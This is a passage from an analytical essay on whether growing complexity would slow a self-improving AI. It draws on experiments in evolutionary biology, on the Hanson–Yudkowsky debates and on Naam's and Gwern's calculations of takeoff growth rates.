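| B only | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| A and B | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The organism can now leave the old peak and reach a fitness of 0.80 in four single steps, each of which raises fitness. C changes first, which raises fitness to 0.55. Then A changes (0.60), then B (0.70), and finally C changes back (0.80).

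The bypass works only because C alters the effect of A. If changing C added 0.05 to the fitness of every combination, the organism would rise to 0.55 and get stuck there, because changing A would then lower its fitness to 0.45. A new part that is independent of the others offers one improvement but leaves the rest of the organism as stuck as before. The bypass therefore requires coupling, which also blocked the direct route.

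Conrad estimated how much time such a bypass could save. If a population of size A needs n particular mutations at the same time, and each occurs with probability p, the wait is roughly

T ≈ 1/(A·pⁿ)

With 10 billion bacteria and Conrad's figure of one in 10 billion for p, a double mutation takes about 10 billion generations. Four successive single mutations would take about four generations, plus the time each needs to spread. Even if only a million bacteria carry each new combination when the next mutation arises, the four steps take about 40,000 generations.

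In *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths*, Wu, Dai and colleagues (2016) looked for detours among all 160,000 combinations of amino acids at four positions in a bacterial protein that binds to antibodies. They sampled about 20,000 cases where two changes helped only if they occurred together. More than 40 percent of these had a detour through a different amino acid at one of the two positions. Fewer than 20 percent had one through a temporary change at another position, as in the example with gene C.

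The second kind might be much more common in the whole protein, which has 56 positions. For any blocked pair, there are 38 possible detours through another of the four positions that Wu and colleagues studied, and 1,026 through another position in the whole protein. But they chose these four positions because changes there interact unusually strongly. A position that does not interact with the blocked pair cannot open a detour, so the number of useful detours may rise much more slowly than the number of positions.

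Conrad thought that isolated peaks become rarer as dimensions are added. On a completely random landscape, one in 11 combinations of ten genes is a peak, compared with one in 21 for twenty genes. An organism with ten genes that is stuck on a peak has a one in 12 chance that an eleventh gene will offer a step upwards, and it needs 11 new genes for an even chance. But in Kauffman's model, the landscape for twenty genes still has far more peaks in total than the one for ten, so a step upwards may lead only to another, slightly higher peak.

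*A framework for evolutionary systems biology* notes that a population stuck in some dimensions can bypass the obstacle by evolving in others only if the relevant part of the landscape stays the same for long enough and genetic correlations do not interfere.

Conrad saw another problem, that extra parts tend to make a system unstable. He relied on a result by the ecologist Robert May for systems whose parts are connected at random. If there are m parts, any two interact with probability C, and the average interaction has strength s, the system is almost certain to be unstable when m is large and

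s√(mC) > 1

If half of all pairs of parts interact with a strength of 0.1, the limit is 200 parts. Halving the strength raises the limit to 800. An organism just beyond the limit may be easy to change, but a minor disturbance could kill it.

Conrad concluded that evolvable organisms need parts that can stand in for one another, separate compartments, and many weak interactions rather than a few strong ones. He compared a protein to a mattress, in which one broken spring matters less when there are more springs. Such redundancy is a disadvantage to the individual, but he argued that it can spread along with the useful traits it makes possible. It also increases the number of parts much more than the length of the shortest description, like the near-copies in the payroll program.

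### Evolving a complex function from simpler ones

Conrad thought that random mutation and selection could not evolve computer programs, because almost any blind change to a program's structure breaks it. But by 2003 Lenski and three colleagues were evolving programs in Avida, a software world of digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for computing time. Avida's programming language tolerates mutation better than most. For example, a program finds where to jump by matching a pattern instead of using a numbered address.

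*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) tests whether these organisms could evolve the complex logic function EQU, which compares two strings of 32 bits and marks the places where they agree. The language has only one logic operation, NAND, and a program must carry it out at least five times, in the right order, to perform EQU. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write had 19 instructions. The first organisms could copy themselves but not perform any logic function.

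Performing a logic function gave an organism more computing time, and harder functions brought larger rewards. The simplest doubled the organism's supply, while EQU multiplied it by 32. The researchers varied which functions earned a reward:

| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| EQU and all eight simpler functions | 50 | 23 |
| EQU and six or seven simpler functions | 360 | 124 |
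| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU failed to evolve it even though they tried more variants, about 21 million on average compared with 12 million when every function earned a reward. No particular simpler function was essential, because EQU evolved at least once in each of the 36 environments that left out one or two rewards.

In one population, the first organism to perform EQU had 60 instructions and needed 35 of them for the function. Of these 35, 22 also served simpler functions. This is good evidence for the enabling argument that a system with more working parts can provide material for further improvements. The change just before EQU appeared had made the organism worse by destroying NAND, one of the simplest functions. Only two organisms ever carried that version. Reversing the harmful change also eliminated EQU. A population can therefore sometimes cross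 a valley without Conrad's bypass, because a few unfit members survive long enough for the next mutation.

In 20 of the 23 successful populations, the mutation that completed EQU also removed at least one function that the parent could perform. The reward for EQU was large enough to outweigh these losses. A smaller reward might not have been, since 20 of the 23 mutations would have been harmful if EQU had earned no reward.

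Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to object that rewarding the simpler functions had biased the experiment. They answered that this is exactly what evolutionary theory requires, because complex features evolve from simpler ones that were useful themselves. That is a fair defence of Darwin, but the enabling argument also requires useful intermediate steps to be available wherever complexity grows, and in Avida the researchers supplied them. They also did not test whether organisms with many functions gained another faster than organisms with few, so the experiment does not show that complexity sped up improvement.

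### Has evolution favoured complexity?

The most familiar argument from biology is that life began with single cells and now includes animals with brains. Miconi (2008), in *Evolution and complexity*, accepts that the complexity of the most complex organisms has increased over time, and thinks no serious author has denied it; the dispute is about what caused the increase.

In a simple model, 1,000 lineages all start at the lowest possible level of complexity. At each step, every lineage is equally likely to become one unit more or less complex, except that none can fall below the minimum. After 100 steps, the most complex lineage will probably be a little over 30 units above the minimum, and after 10,000 steps it will be more than 300 above. The average also rises, although nothing favours complexity. Most lineages stay much closer to the minimum than to the most complex lineage.

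The palaeontologist Daniel McShea calls a rise of this kind a *passive* trend. In a *driven* trend, lineages tend to become more complex whatever their starting complexity. Researchers can tell the two apart by looking at lineages well above the minimum, which in a passive trend become simpler about as often as they become more complex.

Miconi argues that the history of life fits a passive trend better. Bacteria and other simple cells still outnumber everything else and live in more environments. Many lineages have also become simpler. Parasites have lost organs that their free-living ancestors needed, dust mites have lost their stomachs, and some cavefish have lost their eyes. A contagious dog cancer descends from a dog's cells and now lives as a single-celled parasite.

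Selection has also clearly favoured complexity in some cases. Cells that use oxygen in an elaborate chemical cycle can get up to 36 molecules of ATP, the cell's energy carrier, from one molecule of glucose, while cells that ferment it get two. Human ancestors evolved larger brains despite the energy these consume. Some biologists expect increases in complexity to be common because predators and prey, or hosts and parasites, force each other to become more sophisticated. Miconi replies that a simple competitor can often defeat a complex one by exploiting a weakness. Such local pressures can make some lineages more complex and others simpler without producing an overall drive toward complexity.

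Neither kind of trend towards complexity measures how easy complex organisms are to improve. A fish species that loses its eyes in dark caves may become better adapted by becoming simpler. Even a driven trend towards complexity could arise just because complex designs were useful, even if they were hard to evolve.

Biologists cannot say whether complexity has grown faster over time, because they have no common scale for comparing the size of the step from bacteria to cells with nuclei with that of the step from early animals to mammals. Someone could still argue from the dates that it has. Cells with nuclei appeared perhaps two billion years ago, animals about 600 million years ago, and large brains much later. Such a speedup would support the enabling side, because in the random walk the record for complexity rises more and more slowly.

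The human line is also a biased example, for the reason Shulman and Bostrom gave about observers. A similar bias appears in Avida, where most mutations are harmful or have no effect, yet 45 of the 111 steps that led to EQU in the population described above increased fitness. Lenski and colleagues found this unsurprising, since they were tracing the ancestors of eventual winners. Someone who saw only that line would greatly overestimate how often mutations help, and would miss the 27 populations that did not evolve EQU.

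Miconi gives a reason to think that existing complexity helps. Randomly changing a working clock is much more likely to produce another working clock than throwing gears together at random, so selection makes complex designs easier to reach by preserving good starting points. But this compares changing a clock with building one from nothing, while the enabling argument requires that a complicated clock be easier to improve than a simple one.

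Miconi also points out that programmers who evolve digital organisms have struggled to produce anything like the growth of complexity in nature. He proposes that even a passive trend toward complexity requires more possible changes that lead to successful designs of equal or greater complexity than changes that lead to competitors that would wipe out the present design. This can stop being true at any time, for example if one mutation produces a very efficient simple organism.

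### Evolvability without added complexity

Recent experiments have found large differences in evolvability between organisms that are almost equally complex. *Idiosyncratic evolvability among single-point ribosomal mutants towards multi-aminoglycoside resistance* (2025) compares bacteria made resistant to the antibiotic streptomycin by different single mutations in the same gene. Some then evolved resistance to related antibiotics much more easily than others, and a few could not do so at all under the conditions of the experiment. Among those that could, the bacteria that started out more vulnerable tended to gain more resistance, but their initial vulnerability explained only about a quarter of the variation in gains. The mutants all had the same number of genes, but a single change in one gene had altered which further changes could help.

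In another experiment, described in *Synthetic Approaches*, Barnett and colleagues repeatedly forced populations of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* to switch between two ways of life. One lineage evolved a short repeated sequence in a regulatory gene, where copying errors were especially common. These errors turned the gene's effect on and off, so the lineage could adapt again each time conditions changed. The repeated sequence made the lineage more evolvable by making mutations more frequent in a useful place, without adding many more places to mutate.

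Extra parts, such as a spare gene or the third gene in Conrad's bypass, also help only under particular conditions. How easily an organism can improve therefore depends on how its parts are organized, and we cannot predict from their number whether the next improvement will be easier or harder.

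## Does evidence from evolution apply to an AI that redesigns itself?

On 8 September 1998 Yudkowsky argued that human evolution is a poor guide to how a seed AI would develop. Natural selection improved the human mind without itself becoming better at improving minds, whereas a seed AI would improve itself, so each improvement would also make it better at making further ones.

Hanson replied that AIs would also be under selection. Something would code for their structure, as genes do for animals, and the structures that got copied most would become common. Yudkowsky answered on 10 September that a single AI that neither reproduces nor mutates at random is not evolving in the biologist's sense. Hanson's point applies to a population of competing AIs, but their improvements would not have to come from selection. Car buyers also select among designs, yet cars improve far faster than animals.

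Hanson's stronger reply is that human cultures choose what to teach their young, so they are as "self-enhancing" as anyone could ask. Yudkowsky answered that evolution made people smarter, and smarter people improved their culture and increased their numbers, but their intelligence did not improve itself or evolution. In a seed AI, the rate of progress would depend on the AI's own ability, which he wrote as y′ = P(y), where y is ability and P(y) is the rate of progress. He offered the equation only to show why the other comparisons fail, and said he would bet everything he owned against a real AI following it. The equation does not specify whether the rate of progress rises or falls as ability grows.

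Lenski's bacteria improve more and more slowly, but the process that improves them has constant ability, so their slowdown is weak evidence about an AI whose ability grows. However, if a process of constant ability can keep improving minds at a steady pace, a process that gets better at the work should improve them faster, provided it is good enough to start.

### What a designer can do that selection cannot

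Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, uses evolution in this second way, as a limit on how hard the problem can be. He argues that if blind selection could keep improving brains, engineers should find the same improvements no harder, because they have abilities that selection lacks.

One of these is foresight. Freely rotating wheels are very efficient, but evolution has almost never produced one, because half a wheel is of little use to an animal. Engineers can picture the finished wheel and work towards it. They can also accept a temporary loss to reach a better design, which weakens any slowing argument based on populations stuck on low fitness peaks. Foresight also weakens the enabling argument. Spare genes, neutral networks and Conrad's bypass help a blind search get past obstacles that a designer may be able to see and avoid, so an AI might gain much less from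 extra parts than organisms do.

A designer can also make several changes together, even if each is useless without the others, and can choose the direction of each one. In Orr's model, where mutations are random, an organism with 400 traits adapts 580 times more slowly than one with 25. A designer could instead test a small change in each trait separately, then change all the traits in the directions that helped. This takes 16 times as many tests for 400 traits as for 25. Most of the slowdown in Orr's model therefore comes from the randomness of mutation, although a designer would still face some of it. If the traits interact strongly, separate tests no longer predict the combined result, and the designer loses much of this advantage.

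Finally, every intermediate stage in evolution has to work. Each ancestor of a living animal had to survive long enough to reproduce, so evolution could never take the animal apart and rebuild it. Programmers can leave a program broken for weeks, and an AI could rebuild a copy of itself while the original keeps running. This difference weakens arguments that complexity slows self-improvement when they rely on parts that evolution can no longer change, such as the genetic code. It also removes some of the support that the Avida experiment gave the enabling side, because evolution in Avida needed rewards for simpler functions to reach EQU, while the researchers could write an EQU program directly.

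Yudkowsky concludes that each improvement should always be easier for engineers than for evolution. He says he would be astonished if engineers took eighty years to match the early human species *Homo erectus* and another ninety to reach modern humans, since evolution took far longer to produce *Homo erectus* than to get from there to modern humans. He concedes that the engineers' advantage could vary between stages, so they might find the first vastly easier than evolution did and the second only slightly easier.

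Another problem with using evolution as a limit is that evolution tests designs for free, on enormous numbers of animals living in the real world. An engineer who learns more from each test may still progress more slowly if each one takes a month and is expensive. The limit is therefore more convincing for improvements that a designer can work out by thinking than for those that need many tests.

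### Copying errors and the speed limit

Natural selection also has to spend effort on keeping what it has already achieved. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, tried to calculate how much useful information it can maintain in a mammal's genes:

1. Mammals miscopy about one DNA letter in 100 million in each generation.
2. Selection removes a harmful mutation only when its carriers die or fail to reproduce. A severe mutation may kill its first carrier, while one that adds 0.01 percent to the risk of death may spread to 10,000 animals before it kills one. Either way, each mutation costs one death on average.
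3. A species can afford only so many deaths. If half the young die or fail to reproduce, selection has eliminated half the possibilities, which is one bit of information.
4. At this error rate, one bit of selection per generation can protect about 100 million letters. Each letter holds two bits, so the useful information in the human genome must fit into 25 megabytes.

Yudkowsky wrote a simulation to check the argument, and it did not produce the expected limit. Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, rewrote the program and found that the amount of information that selection could maintain varied with the inverse square of the mutation rate. Halving the mutation rate would then quadruple that amount instead of doubling it. Yudkowsky added a warning to the post and advised readers not to cite his calculation.

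According to the LessWrong wiki's summary of the discussion, the mistake is to assume that each death removes only one mutation. Even if each mutation leads to one death, a single death can remove many mutations, because the animals that carry the most are the most likely to die. Suppose the members of a population carry an average of 10,000 harmful mutations each, with a standard deviation of 100. If the half with the most mutations die, the survivors' average is about 80 lower. Sexual reproduction then mixes the survivors' genes and restores the spread, so selection can lower the average again in the next generation.

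At the mammalian error rate, the inverse-square rule would allow roughly 10^16 useful letters, millions of times more than the human genome contains. But the rule assumes that selection always removes exactly the worst half. In nature, chance often determines which animals die, so the real limit is probably much lower, and neither formula gives its value.

Biologists had proposed a limit of this kind long before Yudkowsky tried to calculate one. In 1966 George Williams argued that most lineages had reached their limit long ago, and he saw no reason to think mammals were more complex than dinosaurs. Researchers still disagree about how fast a population can gain information. In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, Worden (2022) restates his 1995 claim that the rate depends on selection pressure and is slow. The physicist David MacKay calculated that a sexual population can gain information at a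 rate proportional to the square root of its genome size. For a genome of 100 million bits, that could mean thousands of bits per generation, compared with about one for an asexual population.

Computers can copy a program without error, so even if copying errors stopped organisms from becoming more complex, that would not be evidence that complexity slows the self-improvement of AI. The closest counterpart to the mutation load in an AI is the faults it introduces when it edits its own program. Unlike natural selection, the AI can look for these faults before it starts using the new version.

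Williams's view is also a problem for the enabling side. If he was right, animals kept adapting for hundreds of millions of years, and evolved human brains, without an overall rise in the information their genes carried. In that case, complexity in this sense cannot have kept improvement going.

Animals already get around part of evolution's speed limit by learning. Krakauer (2011), in *Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization*, argues that limits on error repair restrict how fast the genome can gain information from the environment, and that learning can overcome this restriction. An AI could go further by copying what it learns directly into its successors.

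### Must a designer also use trial and error?

Most of a designer's advantages depend on predicting what a change will do. Richard Loosemore (2006) argued in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* that designers of AI cannot do this. SL4 was a mailing list where Yudkowsky and others discussed the future of AI, and Loosemore was criticizing their hope of building a mind from Bayesian inference, the mathematical rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence.

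Loosemore's argument came from research on complex adaptive systems, which consist of many simple units that exchange signals and adapt to one another. Most such systems behave chaotically or settle into one state. A few show orderly large-scale behaviour, which Loosemore thought no mathematics could derive from the rules the units follow. His simplest example was Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which each cell lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive. Some patterns, called gliders, travel across the grid, although the rules contain nothing about movement. Loosemore doubted that any formula could ever produce a description of every such pattern from the rules.

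Loosemore expected a working AI to be a system of this kind. Its designers might choose sensible rules for its parts, and it might do well for a while with a few facts they had supplied, then stop working as it learned more. They would find out how the whole system behaved only by building all of it and letting it develop in a real environment. He did not say that a Bayesian AI must be complex in this sense, but he saw "overwhelming indications" that it would be.

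If he was right, a seed AI would face the same difficulty with its own design. It would have to build and test each new version, so the biological results on coupling would apply to it more closely than Yudkowsky allowed. The comparison would still be partial, because an engineer who works by trial and error, unlike mutation, can choose what to try and learn from failures.

The Game of Life also shows how much people can design without a general formula for deriving every possible pattern from the rules. Enthusiasts found useful patterns by experiment, worked out how they interact, and combined them into working computers. Loosemore himself observed that systems with very different rules often produce the same large-scale behaviour. If that holds for minds, many different designs may work, and trial and error would find one sooner.

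Loosemore did not conclude that self-improvement would be slow. In 2006 he believed people could build a general AI by "other approaches", though he thought nobody could absolutely guarantee that it would be friendly. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore 2011), an article he wrote with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, called Good's idea "quite plausible". This is compatible with his critique, which concerns whether designers can predict a result, not how many more trials a complex AI would need than a simple one. An AI could rely entirely on trials and still improve quickly if each trial took little time and few resources.

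### The growth of the human brain

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued again in 2008, this time on the blog Overcoming Bias. In his post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky interpreted human evolution as a series of discoveries, each of which made the next easy to reach. He wrote that "walking at a constant rate, we fell up the stairs," meaning that natural selection itself had not sped up.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky used the pace of human evolution to argue that gains in intelligence had not become sharply harder to achieve. He estimated that the ape-like *Australopithecus* took 3.2 million years to evolve into *Homo erectus*, which took 1.8 million years to evolve into *Homo sapiens*. If each gain had been ten times as hard as the last, the second step should have taken much longer than the first. He admitted that a critic could call these species arbitrary markers,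 and he relied more on brain size, which he thought had grown at a steady or moderately rising rate.

Yudkowsky says that human brains are about four times as large as those of chimpanzees, and uses the same factor for their growth since *Australopithecus*. Typical estimates by anthropologists are somewhat lower:

| Species | Approximate date | Typical brain volume |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | Present | 390 cm³ |
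| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.2 million years ago | 450 cm³ |
| Early *Homo erectus* | 1.7 million years ago | 800 cm³ |
| *Homo sapiens* | Last 200,000 years | 1,350 cm³ |

On these figures, the human brain is about three and a half times the size of a chimpanzee's and three times that of *Australopithecus*. The brain grew by 350 cm³ in the first 1.5 million years and by 550 cm³ in the next 1.5 million, so absolute growth sped up. Proportional growth slowed slightly, from 78 percent to 69 percent. Neither measure shows a collapse in returns, but only the absolute gain supports Yudkowsky's suggestion of an acceleration. If the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees had a brain about the size of a chimpanzee's, there was also very little growth in the three million years or so before *Australopithecus afarensis*, so selection for larger brains was probably not constant throughout.

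By 2013 Yudkowsky agreed that selection on brains had not been steady. The more early humans did with their brains, the more their success depended on having better ones, so selection had almost certainly come to focus on brains. Accelerating gains under steady selection would support the enabling argument by suggesting that brains became easier to improve as they became more sophisticated. Yudkowsky acknowledged that stronger selection could explain the same acceleration even if each improvement was as hard as the last, so he did not claim that improvement had become easier.

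Yudkowsky doubted that brains had become much harder to improve as humans evolved, with stronger selection making up the difference. A mutation that raises fitness by 3 percent has about a 6 percent chance of spreading through the population, and in a population of 500,000 this takes about 875 generations. If the benefit were a hundred times smaller, the chance would be 0.06 percent and the spread would take 87,500 generations, or more than two million years. Human brains could hardly have evolved as fast as they did if most improvements had brought so little benefit.

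However, this sets a minimum only for the gain in fitness, and the gain in intelligence may have been much smaller. When people compete for mates or status, someone only slightly cleverer than a rival can win outright. Yudkowsky mentions this possibility in connection with sexual selection but considers it a strained reading of the evidence as a whole. Yet he also attributes the stronger selection on brains to competition over who had the better one, and such competition could give large rewards for small differences in intelligence. Fitness returns could then stay high while each mutation added less and less intelligence.

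Yudkowsky's argument from energy is more original. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same thinking with 19 percent of the body's energy instead of 20. If extra thinking were of little use, selection would favour a smaller brain and use the saved energy elsewhere in the body. Human brains grew instead, so additional brain tissue must have become more valuable. In *New report*, the post that announced the paper, Yudkowsky says this was "presumably" because of better wiring. That would be an example of one improvement raising the value of another. But a richer diet could also have made large brains easier to sustain, without any change in their wiring.

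He also argued that if returns had fallen sharply, other species should have nearly caught up with humans, the way many species have evolved comparable poisons. But modern humans did have close rivals, such as Neanderthals, whose brains were at least as large as ours and who survived until about 40,000 years ago. We may have no close rivals today because we displaced them.

Even if Yudkowsky is right about the returns, the evolution of the human brain is evidence on only part of the dispute about complexity. He notes that the human brain looks like an enlarged chimpanzee brain, with much the same anatomy and some adjustments. It has many more neurons, but the genetic instructions for growing it changed comparatively little. Human evolution therefore suggests that a system can keep improving as it gains more parts of the same kinds, but it is much weaker evidence about a system whose parts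 become more tightly coupled.

### Culture and accumulated knowledge

Hanson attributed human success mainly to what people learn from one another. In 1998 he pointed out that people had become far more capable over the past hundred thousand years with little genetic change. He also thought history showed sudden changes in how fast humanity grew, but no sudden jumps in its size. For example, the number of Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe, did not multiply a hundredfold in a few years.

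Hanson applied the same idea to self-improving tools in posts collected in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. In the 1960s, the engineer Douglas Engelbart tried to build computer tools that would help his team build better ones. The team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it never became radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson took this as further evidence that progress depends on many small insights, which usually come from a large community. Yudkowsky thought human brains had succeeded where Engelbart failed because their improvements contributed more to further improvements.

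A group can accumulate far more knowledge without better brains if it passes on more of what it learns. Suppose a band of early humans discovers ten useful techniques in each generation. If it passes on none of them, it never knows more than ten. If each generation passes on 90 percent of what it knows, the total levels off at 100, and at 99 percent, it levels off at 1,000. Doubling the band's inventiveness would only double these totals. A small improvement in language or teaching could therefore account for much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees, so a better brain would not necessarily give an AI a similar leap.

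Yudkowsky took seriously the objection that if learning to share knowledge was a threshold humans have already crossed, nobody can gain by crossing it again. He replied that humans may be only slightly past it. People still spend years learning what others already know, while an AI could copy a skill exactly. In the example, a band that passed on everything would keep accumulating techniques without limit. He also thought chimpanzees would probably never understand algebra even if they could share everything they knew, so better brains and better communication must have worked together.

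Brain size and knowledge may also have driven each other's growth. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that as early humans accumulated know-how, selection favoured brains that were better at learning it, and those brains let them accumulate more. In that case the two rose together, and we cannot tell from the fossil record alone how much each contributed.

MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) still cited the gap between humans and chimpanzees as evidence that differences in intelligence bring large differences in practical power. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects that each brain had to learn from scratch, over billions of small steps, and lost what it had learned when it died, before evolution took its next step. Pope argues that a sudden acceleration was inevitable once people could build on what earlier generations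 had learned. AI developers don't normally discard everything a system has learned each time they make a small change to how it learns, so Pope sees no reason to expect the same leap from AI.

*Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* proposes a way to test one version of this idea. If evolution had merely neglected culture, perhaps 100,000 years of moderate selection for it should make chimpanzees much better at accumulating knowledge, even without larger brains. If they didn't become much better, that would suggest that culture depends on other abilities that are harder to evolve. Nobody can run the experiment, but it clarifies how the two explanations differ.

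### The problem of a single case

All these readings rest on one species, and we would not be here if it had not become intelligent. Yudkowsky tried to correct for this with a result from Hanson and from Shulman and Bostrom's work on observers. Suppose many lockpickers each have five hours to open five locks, and each lock takes much longer than that on average. The few who succeed will tend to have spent about the same time on every lock, even if one normally takes ten hours and another a hundred, so we can't judge from their times how hard each lock is.

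If evolving intelligence required several very unlikely steps, those steps should be spread fairly evenly over the history of life, hundreds of millions of years apart. The change from *Australopithecus* to modern humans took only a few million years, which is too short for it to be one of those steps. Yudkowsky concluded that this change was about as easy as it looks, and that any hidden difficulty probably came much earlier, before animals as intelligent as mice evolved.

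That is a reasonable answer to the worry that Earth was exceptionally lucky. But it doesn't show how often a lineage with ape-level intelligence goes on to reach human intelligence, because many lineages can evolve at once and only one needs to reach it. Chimpanzees descend from the same ancestor as humans and have had just as much time to evolve, yet their brains are less than a third the size of ours.

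## How much must complexity raise the cost of improvement to prevent runaway growth?

A self-improving AI can improve at an accelerating rate even if each improvement is harder than the last, as long as its ability to make improvements grows faster than their difficulty. Bostrom expresses this as the ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance. To tell when complexity would slow the AI down, we have to specify how both change as the AI becomes more capable.

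### The growth equation

Let I be the AI's ability. Suppose the effort it can put into improving itself grows in proportion to I^a, and the work needed for each further unit of ability grows in proportion to I^b. Bostrom's ratio then becomes

dI/dt = kI^p, where p = a − b

The constant k sets the initial speed. If a is 1, an AI that becomes twice as able does twice as much useful research in a month. If b is 0.5, each doubling of ability raises the work needed for the next unit of ability by 41 percent.

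Going from 2 units of ability to 4 means gaining twice as many units as going from 1 to 2. Each unit takes 2^b times as much work, and the AI supplies 2^a times as much effort, so each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. In the following cases b is always 0.5 and the first doubling takes a year:

| Growth of effort (a) | p | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
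|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 41% longer | 75 years |
| 1.5 | 1 | The same | 10 years |
| 2 | 1.5 | 29% shorter | 3.3 years |

Growth runs away if p is above 1. When p is 1.5, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit within about 3.4 years. The work per unit of ability rises just as steeply in this case as in the one that takes 75 years, so that rise alone does not determine whether growth runs away.

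The condition is easier to apply to whole doublings. Complexity prevents runaway growth when each doubling of ability takes at least twice as much work as the last if a is 1, or at least four times as much if a is 2. The imaginary engineer Hanson described in 1998, for whom each 1 percent gain was 1 percent harder than the one before, is exactly on the border, where growth is exponential.

Coupling between parts can greatly increase the speedup needed for runaway growth. In McNerney and colleagues' model, each halving of a machine's cost takes 2^(γd) times as many attempts as the one before, where d is the number of parts involved in every change. If we count a halved cost as a doubling of ability, an AI that improved itself by this kind of random search would run away only if a were greater than γd. With γ = 1 and d = 5, each doubling of ability would have to let the AI make attempts more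 than 32 times as fast. At the rate of improvement typical of manufacturing, the speedup would have to be between eight and nine times. An AI that could predict the effects of its changes would need a much smaller speedup.

Whether growth speeds up does not determine how fast it is. If the first doubling takes a day and p is 0.5, ten doublings take about 75 days, which is a hard takeoff even though each doubling takes longer than the last. If the first doubling takes 50 years and p is 1.5, the runaway takes about 170 years.

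### Naam's calculation

In an early 2014 blog post, *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the science-fiction writer Ramez Naam used a similar calculation to argue against a hard takeoff. He pointed out that many problems get harder much faster than they get bigger. For example, simulating a molecular system twice the size takes at least four times as much computation, even with the fastest and least accurate methods. Naam supposed that designing intelligence is similar, so that a mind twice as intelligent is four times as hard to design.

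His original post, which the essayist Gwern quotes in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, concluded that an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a new AI only 70 percent as intelligent as itself. If the team's intelligence is 1, the AI's is 2, and it can do twice as much work as the team. Under the square rule, twice the work produces √2 (about 1.41) times as much intelligence, and 1.41 is about 70 percent of 2.

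But the team's work had produced a mind of intelligence 2, so twice as much work should produce one of 2.83. Naam corrected the figure in an update to the post. In it, the AI designs a successor 40 percent more intelligent than itself, which designs one 19 percent more intelligent, and the gains keep shrinking until intelligence reaches twice that of the first AI.

This ceiling depends on the assumptions that every AI gets only as much time as the human team had and that it designs its successor from scratch. Close to the ceiling, an AI spends all its time designing a mind hardly more intelligent than itself, although it could get an equally intelligent one by copying its own files.

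Suppose instead that each AI starts from its own design. Under the square rule, the first AI embodies four units of work (2²), and in the time the team took, it can do eight more. Starting from scratch, those eight units produce a mind of intelligence √8, or 2.83. Added to the four units already in the design, they produce one of √12, or 3.46. The two versions soon diverge:

| Designer's product | Designing from scratch | Building on the existing design |
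|---|---|---|
| First AI | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Second AI | 2.83 | 3.46 |
| Third AI | 3.36 | 5.09 |
| Fourth AI | 3.67 | 6.80 |
| Fifth AI | 3.83 | 8.57 |
| Long run | Never more than 4 | Rises by nearly 2 each time |

Dropping the time limit also removes the ceiling, even if every AI starts from scratch. The first AI can then double its intelligence by working twice as long as the team did, and its successor can double its own by working four times as long as the team.

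Naam's conclusion that there would be no takeoff follows from his assumptions, but his square rule alone does not guarantee it. Under that rule, the total work grows as I², so the work for each further unit of intelligence grows in proportion to I, and b in the growth equation is 1. He also assumed that an AI twice as intelligent does twice as much work, so a is 1 and p is 0. Intelligence then grows by a constant amount per unit of time, and each doubling takes twice as long as the last. But if an AI twice as intelligent did more than four times as much useful work, perhaps because it also thought faster, growth would run away under the same square rule.

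In a follow-up post that Gwern also quotes, Naam presented a chart by a reader, Paul Baumbart, who had tried several other rules for how difficulty rises with intelligence. Almost any rule in which difficulty rose faster than intelligence led to a ceiling. Naam thought difficulty might even rise exponentially, as it does for exactly simulating a quantum system.

Exponential difficulty would be a much more serious obstacle than the square rule. Yudkowsky calls the result an "intelligence fizzle" and describes an AI that gains log(w) units of ability to reinvest when it invests w units of work. If it starts with 1,000 units, it gains 6.9. Reinvesting those raises the gain only to 6.915, and the next round makes almost no difference. Even if the AI kept working, its progress would eventually slow for any fixed value of a, because an exponential outgrows every power of I.

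### Gwern's replies

Gwern questions whether the problems that matter are so hard. Computer scientists' proofs of exponential difficulty are about finding exact solutions in the worst case, and people often don't need exact solutions. The standard example is the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest route through a set of cities. Researchers have found the exact answer for 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had also found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.05 percent of the shortest possible. Similarly, an AI could settle for a good design instead of the best one. This weakens the case for exponential difficulty, but it doesn't show how difficult it is to design a better mind.

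Gwern's second reply is that Naam held the amount of computation fixed. Even if each doubling of intelligence takes much more computation than the last, an AI may still be able to obtain it, since people could build far more hardware than they have. Naam acknowledged that his chart left out the benefit of new hardware. How much this reply helps depends on how quickly the AI can get the hardware. Renting a thousand existing computers takes little time, but building a new chip factory takes years.

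Gwern also objects that an intelligence explosion needs no "escape velocity". Intelligence has to grow past the human level, but Good and Vinge never required it to grow forever. Small advantages can also have large consequences. On 2016 ratings, the chess program Komodo would win about 94 percent of games against Magnus Carlsen at his best, and 99.8 percent of five-game matches.

These are good reasons to take even a slowly improving AI seriously, but they concern its eventual power. Naam was mainly arguing against a transformation "in the blink of an eye". A process with a p of 0.5 could produce an AI that surpassed people at everything while still leaving them decades to prepare.

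### How fast has research become harder?

We cannot use the equation to predict which kind of growth will occur until someone measures its exponents. William Hertling (2014), in *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears*, disagreed with Naam but compared the question to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilizations in the galaxy by multiplying several quantities that nobody knows precisely.

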